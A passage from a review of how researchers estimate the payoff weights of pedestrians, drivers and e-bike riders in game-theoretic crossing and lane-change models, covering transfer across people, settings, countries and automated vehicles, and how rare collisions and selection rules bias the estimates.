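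This method is better at identifying mechanisms than at estimating their weights. The researchers kept hundreds of combinations of parameter values for each version and treated them as a population of different people, so there is no single collision cost to report. They also acknowledge that a very different theory might explain the same behaviour, such as one in which people follow simple visual rules without predicting anything.

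The model only partly explains one of the five behaviours. When drivers don't give way, they speed up less in the model than in real life. Markkula and colleagues suggest that real drivers may also want to shorten the pedestrian's wait, a motive that social value orientation could represent. A driver who speeds up to get out of the pedestrian's way would look just like one who speeds up to go first.

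## Do weights fitted in one setting hold in another?

Different weights can fit one crossing equally well but predict different behavior at another, so the choice of test data matters. Testing a model on new trials by the same people shows whether its weights reflect lasting habits or just chance. Testing it on new people in the same setting shows whether weights fitted to some people describe others. Testing it in a new setting shows whether the weights describe people or only the place where they were filmed. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of models of how people choose routes and activities, notes that a learned reward carries over only if it captures a stable preference rather than local congestion or sensor flaws.

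### New drivers on familiar roads

Models reproduce the behaviour of drivers they were fitted to much more accurately than they predict the behaviour of new ones. *Empirically Calibrated Differential Games for Simulating Heterogeneous Driver Interactions at Urban Intersections* (Khakpour, Li and colleagues, 2026) models drivers at a junction as players who continuously choose how to steer and accelerate. Each driver has ten parameters, including weights for speed, comfort and avoiding conflicts, and a delay in noticing what others do. When the parameters were fitted separately to each of 819 vehicles in Washington, D.C., the model's positions were off by 1.00 metre on average. For 96 vehicles left out of the fit, when the model was given only their routes, the error was 7.42 metres.

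That was still the best result of the models compared. In cross-validation, which tests a model on each part of the data after fitting it to the rest, the game's error was 3.61 metres smaller than that of SUMO, a widely used traffic simulator calibrated on the same kind of data. But the game's error was only 0.33 metres smaller than that of a version in which drivers plan independently, so most of the improvement over SUMO comes from something other than drivers anticipating each other.

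Weights may lose little accuracy when applied to a similar road. *NOVA* (2026) fitted a lane-change model's weights on one of two Californian motorways, the I-80 or the US-101, and then predicted unseen drivers on the other without refitting. Averaged over moving left, staying and moving right, accuracy was 74% for one transfer and 67% for the other, compared with 33% for guessing. However, the weights from the US-101 correctly predicted only 49% of moves to the right on the I-80, which the paper attributes to a different lane layout.

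### From the simulator to the street

The 32 pairs in the linked simulators at Leeds were in no danger of a real collision. Kalantari, Lin and colleagues (*Testing the Validity of Multiparticipant Distributed Simulation*, 2025) recorded two marked crossings in the same city for a week each to check whether people behave similarly on the street. One was staggered, like the simulated crossing, so that pedestrians crossed one lane at a time. The other was an ordinary zebra crossing. After exclusions, 562 meetings between pedestrians and vehicles remained.

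In both the simulator and the street, pedestrians went first more often when the car would take longer to arrive. Across five time gaps, the rates in the two settings had a correlation of 0.94 at the staggered crossing and 0.90 at the ordinary one. These correlations are weaker evidence of agreement than they seem, because any two rates that rise steadily with the gap are strongly correlated, even if one is always much higher. At the staggered crossing, the rates were also close, except at the 5-second gap, where the street rate dipped.

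Other behaviour differed more between the simulator and the street. Drivers who let a pedestrian go first lost an average of 4.5 seconds in the simulator and 2.6 seconds on the street. Pedestrians walked more slowly in the simulator, even though those in the simulator were all under 35 and the street sample included older people. Kalantari and colleagues suggest that people felt less at risk in the simulator.

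They then fitted the same five models to the street data, with slight changes to some formulas. The abstract calls the resulting choice of models "similar (although not identical)", which amounts to this:

| Data | Best model |
|---|---|
| Simulator | Revised payoffs, dual accumulator |
| Street, both crossings | Revised payoffs, dual accumulator |
| Street, ordinary zebra | Wu's payoffs, dual accumulator |
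| Street, staggered | Depends on the measure |

At the staggered crossing, the dual-accumulator models had the smallest prediction errors, but the plain logit formula and Wu's payoffs with the mixed equilibrium did better on criteria that penalise extra parameters. So the result was least clear at the crossing most like the simulated one. The models performed similarly except for the revised payoffs with the mixed equilibrium, which again did worst. The street data included no unmarked crossing, so there was no way to retest the finding that this model gets priority backwards there.

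The ranking of the models was partly the same in the simulator and on the street, but the study doesn't show whether the weights were. The researchers refitted every model to the street data, so they didn't test the simulator weights there. A direct test would keep the simulator weights fixed and use them to predict who goes first on the street.

The weights may well fail such a test, because the revised payoffs calculate a yielding driver's loss from arrival and crossing times, not from the delay the driver actually experienced. If the actual delay is shorter than the calculated one, a driver who dislikes delay just as much will appear to put a lower weight on time.

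The researchers also fitted separate weights for each pair in the simulator but one shared set for everyone on the street. Suppose half of all pedestrians are equally likely to cross or wait at a gap of 3 seconds, the other half at 6 seconds, and each person's log-odds of crossing rise by 2 per second. About 25% of all pedestrians would then cross at 3 seconds and 75% at 6. A single logit curve through these points has a slope of only 0.73 per second, so people would seem much less consistent on the street even if each person behaved the same way in both settings.

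### From Hamburg to Dalian

In *On Intercultural Transferability and Calibration of Heterogeneous Shared Space Motion Models*, Johora and Müller (2022) estimated weights for their shared-space game, in which the driver decides first, using data from one country and tried them in another. They used two-thirds of 104 situations from a street in Hamburg for calibration. First they removed features that did little to explain people's decisions, such as whether another car was following. Then they fitted the weights with a genetic algorithm, which starts with random sets of weights, runs the simulation with each, combines the sets that reproduce the most decisions, and randomly changes some values before trying again.

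On the remaining Hamburg situations, the model predicted 88% of drivers' decisions and 84% of pedestrians' decisions correctly. However, 52 of the 58 pedestrians in these situations continued, so always predicting that the pedestrian would continue would have been right 90% of the time.

Johora and Müller next applied the model to 37 situations from a university campus in Dalian, China, where cars met crowds of pedestrians. The average distance between simulated and real positions was:

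| | Cars | Pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| Hamburg | 4.6 m | 1.7 m |
| Dalian, model unchanged | 6.9 m | 5.6 m |
| Dalian, model adjusted | 4.8 m | 3.7 m |

One courtesy feature had opposite effects in Hamburg and Dalian. In Hamburg, a driver who was already stopping for one person usually gave way to the next as well, so the model added 2 to the payoff for slowing down. In Dalian, such a driver was less likely to give way, so the adjusted model subtracts this term. A weight with the wrong sign is worse than one that is too large, because it makes the model predict the opposite of what people do.

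Johora and Müller conclude that adding local social norms can adapt the model with reasonable effort. But they also shortened the distance at which road users react to each other, reduced the safety distance, introduced two new parameters and removed a rule that made cars stop for people already walking in front of them. They used the same Dalian recordings to make and test these adjustments, so the smaller errors show that the model can describe behaviour in Dalian but not that it could have predicted it.

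The comparison also can't separate culture from situation. A driver in Hamburg who stops for one pedestrian can soon go on. In front of a crowd, the same driver might have to push forward to avoid waiting indefinitely, and would then look less courteous without having changed.

### Cars, pedestrians and e-bikes

*Vehicles, Pedestrians, and E-bikes* (Zhang, Shu and colleagues, 2024) applies the same payoff formula to different pairings of road users. It studies 503 meetings in Ningbo, China, between someone turning right and someone going straight ahead. In its quantal response model, the payoff for going depends on the player's own speed divided by their distance from the conflict point. If both go, each also incurs a loss that depends on the other's speed divided by distance, the same proxy for danger as Wu's *k*. The researchers estimated the weights separately for each pairing, along with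 a precision parameter.

The estimated precision was 5.3 for cars and pedestrians, 4.4 for cars and e-bikes, and 2.2 for e-bikes and pedestrians. Zhang and colleagues call precision rationality and conclude that people made more errors and irrational decisions in the games with e-bikes. Their data can't support this, because the payoff weights had no fixed unit, so the precision can't be estimated separately from them. Both players in each pairing also shared one precision value, so even a reliable low value would imply that the pedestrians were as irrational as the riders.

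The data can determine the products of weight and precision, which give each factor's effect on the log-odds of going:

| Player | Other player | Own speed/distance | Other's speed/distance, if both go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | Turning car | 4.4 | −14.9 |
| Pedestrian | Turning e-bike | −0.3 | −2.1 |
| E-bike going straight | Turning car | 8.0 | −8.5 |
| Turning e-bike | Pedestrian | 3.3 | −0.7 |
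| Turning car | Pedestrian | 22.3 | −4.5 |
| Turning car | E-bike | 12.5 | −8.6 |

Each road user's weights change with the type of road user they meet. Pedestrians respond seven times as strongly to an approaching car as to an e-bike at the same speed and distance. This makes sense because being hit by a car is much worse, but the formula has no term for the type of vehicle, so the weight reflects the difference. If a planner simulated a path shared with e-bikes using weights from pedestrians' meetings with cars, the simulated pedestrians would be far too cautious. The exact ratio is uncertain because there were only 60 meetings between e-bikes and pedestrians. Four of the twelve effects (4.4, −0.3, −0.7 and −4.5) rest on weights that were not statistically significant.

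### When the other driver is a machine

People may behave more boldly towards automated vehicles because they expect these vehicles to yield, even if they fear a collision as much as before. Bolder behaviour therefore doesn't necessarily mean that their payoff weights have changed.

*Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) uses recordings from Waymo's automated cars to compare 706 cases of a human driver cutting in front of the Waymo car with 3,172 of a human driver cutting in front of another. The median gap was 7.58 metres in front of the automated car and 9.57 metres in front of human drivers. Among cases where the cars behind were travelling at similar speeds, the medians were 7.51 and 9.25 metres, respectively. However, gaps under 5 metres were less common in front of the automated car (9%, compared with 14%).

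Alhuraish and colleagues offer two explanations. Drivers may deliberately exploit a car that will let them in, or they may feel less at risk because it brakes reliably. In both cases, drivers' expectations may have changed while their weights stayed the same. The researchers also note that the automated car keeps a larger distance from the car ahead, which may affect where people cut in. They measured accepted gaps but not refused ones, so they can't tell whether drivers were more willing to accept a given gap or just met different gaps.

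Speed also complicates the comparison. Drivers who cut in were typically 6.9 km/h faster than the automated car, but only 3.8 km/h faster than the human-driven cars. Alhuraish and colleagues see this as a sign that drivers expected the automated car to accommodate them. But when a faster car pulls in ahead, the gap behind it grows, so a shorter gap is less dangerous and a driver with ordinary caution could accept it.

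Automated vehicles also differ from one another. *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps* (Broaddus, DiPirro and colleagues, 2026) uses data from 50 people who drove in virtual reality and met three kinds of automated car at a junction. One always yielded, one never did, and one imitated human drivers. For each kind, the researchers fitted a linear formula that predicts the driver's pedal use from both cars' recent positions. In one layout, drivers braked near the car that always yielded and the car that imitated humans, but accelerated when the car that never yielded was about to clear the junction.

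The formulas describe people's responses rather than their payoffs, and a person with fixed payoffs should respond differently to cars that behave differently. The fit is also hard to judge. Broaddus and colleagues stress that every formula had a mean squared error below 1, where the maximum is 4. But pedal use runs from −1 to 1, so a formula that always predicted no pedal use would also have an error of at most 1.

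Other evidence on attitudes to automated vehicles is mixed. Ye and colleagues review an Australian survey in which people reported less risk and a stronger intention to cross in front of these vehicles, and another study in which pedestrians were less inclined to cross. In Soni and Fox's low-speed experiment, the passenger's emergency stop made some pedestrians bolder, so the weights from this experiment may not apply to a vehicle with nobody on board.

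None of these studies estimated the same people's weights against both human and software drivers. Researchers could do this in a simulator with one programmed car, telling participants in some trials that a person was driving it and in others that software was. They would also have to ask what participants expected the car to do. If participants expected the same behavior from both drivers but still responded to them differently, that would be evidence of different weights.

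### Ten behaviours from one set of rewards

Researchers can also choose weights by hand and check how many known behaviours they produce, rather than fit them in one setting and apply them in another. *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (Wang, Ebel and colleagues, September 2026) does this with a simulated pedestrian that learns by trial and error. The pedestrian notices at most two approaching cars per lane, judges their distance imprecisely, and can stop, walk, run or step back. It gains 40 points for reaching the other side and loses 120 for being hit, 3 for coming within 3 metres of a car and 0.2 for each second that passes. Ignoring the model's discounting of later rewards, being hit is penalised as much as 600 seconds of delay, and a near miss as much as 15 seconds.

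The researchers compared the simulated pedestrian with ten behaviours from earlier studies. Like real pedestrians, it hesitated and turned back more often in dense traffic, accepted longer gaps more readily, and crossed wide roads in stages more often. It also crossed more often in front of faster cars when the time to arrival was the same. Most effects went clearly in the expected direction, although the increase in running was small and statistically weak. The exact timing differed from human data where the researchers could compare the two.

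Matching the direction of the ten patterns is a modest test of the rewards, because many other values might produce the same patterns. One of the patterns is also disputed. The simulated pedestrian becomes impatient and accepts a gap that it refused earlier, whereas the red-light study in Hong Kong found less crossing after longer waits. Despite its human-like habits, the simulated pedestrian was hit in 7.5% of 10,000 crossings, partly because the researchers had set the traffic not to yield to pedestrians.

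On a map not used in its training, the simulated pedestrian still crossed successfully 82% of the time but was hit in 9.5% of crossings. After further training there, the collision rate fell to 8.2%. In a third environment, with slower and more courteous traffic, further training made it hesitate, run and step back less. A person with stable preferences should likewise want the same things in a new place but learn to behave differently. However, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the rewards themselves, and all the environments were simulated.

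### The cases that are missing

Ordinary recordings can hardly test how much people mind a collision, because collisions are so rare. Nobody collided in the 1,279 encounters in the Leeds simulators, which rules out a collision rate above about one in 430 with 95% confidence. This result is consistent with both the crossing game's rate of one in 500 and a rate of one in a million.

Khakpour and colleagues simulated conflicts tighter than any in their recordings, and with the fitted weights, 43% of these conflicts ended in a collision. They could not identify the weight on avoiding conflicts from the recordings, because normal driving looks much the same over a wide range of values. They removed the collisions by choosing the unidentified weights to meet safety and comfort targets and by making the penalty for contact much steeper. This is sensible for a simulator, but the new weight on avoiding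 conflicts no longer measures how drivers feel about them.

Rare events also make accuracy misleading. If one situation in ten ends with a driver cutting in, a model that never predicts a cut-in is right 90% of the time. *Game-Theoretic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Modeling Competitive Human Driving* therefore also reports the share of predicted cut-ins that actually happened on German motorways. This share was 4.4% for an older game model and 51% for the best new one.

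To get enough conflicts, researchers usually select them with a rule. Pu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Realistic Safety-Critical Scenarios for Vehicle-Pedestrian Interactions*, kept 336 encounters from drone recordings in which the time to collision fell below 5 seconds. The Ningbo study kept pairs of road users who passed the same point within 6 seconds of each other. Pu and colleagues object to the second rule because it leaves out pedestrians who get frightened and return to the kerb before reaching that point, so the most revealing cases may be lost.

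In the Leeds street study, the researchers removed 131 cases in which the car passed first and the pedestrian had not turned towards the crossing. Many of these pedestrians probably had no wish to cross, but some may have been waiting or looking at a phone. If 450 of the remaining 562 pedestrians went first, for example, the share going first would be 80%, but it would fall to 65% with the 131 cases included.

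Such rules can make people in two cities look different when they aren't. Suppose 40% of pedestrians go in both cities, but the rule in one city discards half of those who wait, so that 57% of the recorded pedestrians there go. If the rule discards half of the waiting pedestrians at every gap size, it raises the log-odds of going by 0.69 throughout, so a logit fit still gives the right slope for the gap and only the intercept is wrong. A rule based on closeness probably discards more people at some gap sizes than at others, which changes the slope too. Researchers could correct for this if they recorded how many cases they discarded at each gap size and whether those pedestrians went or waited.
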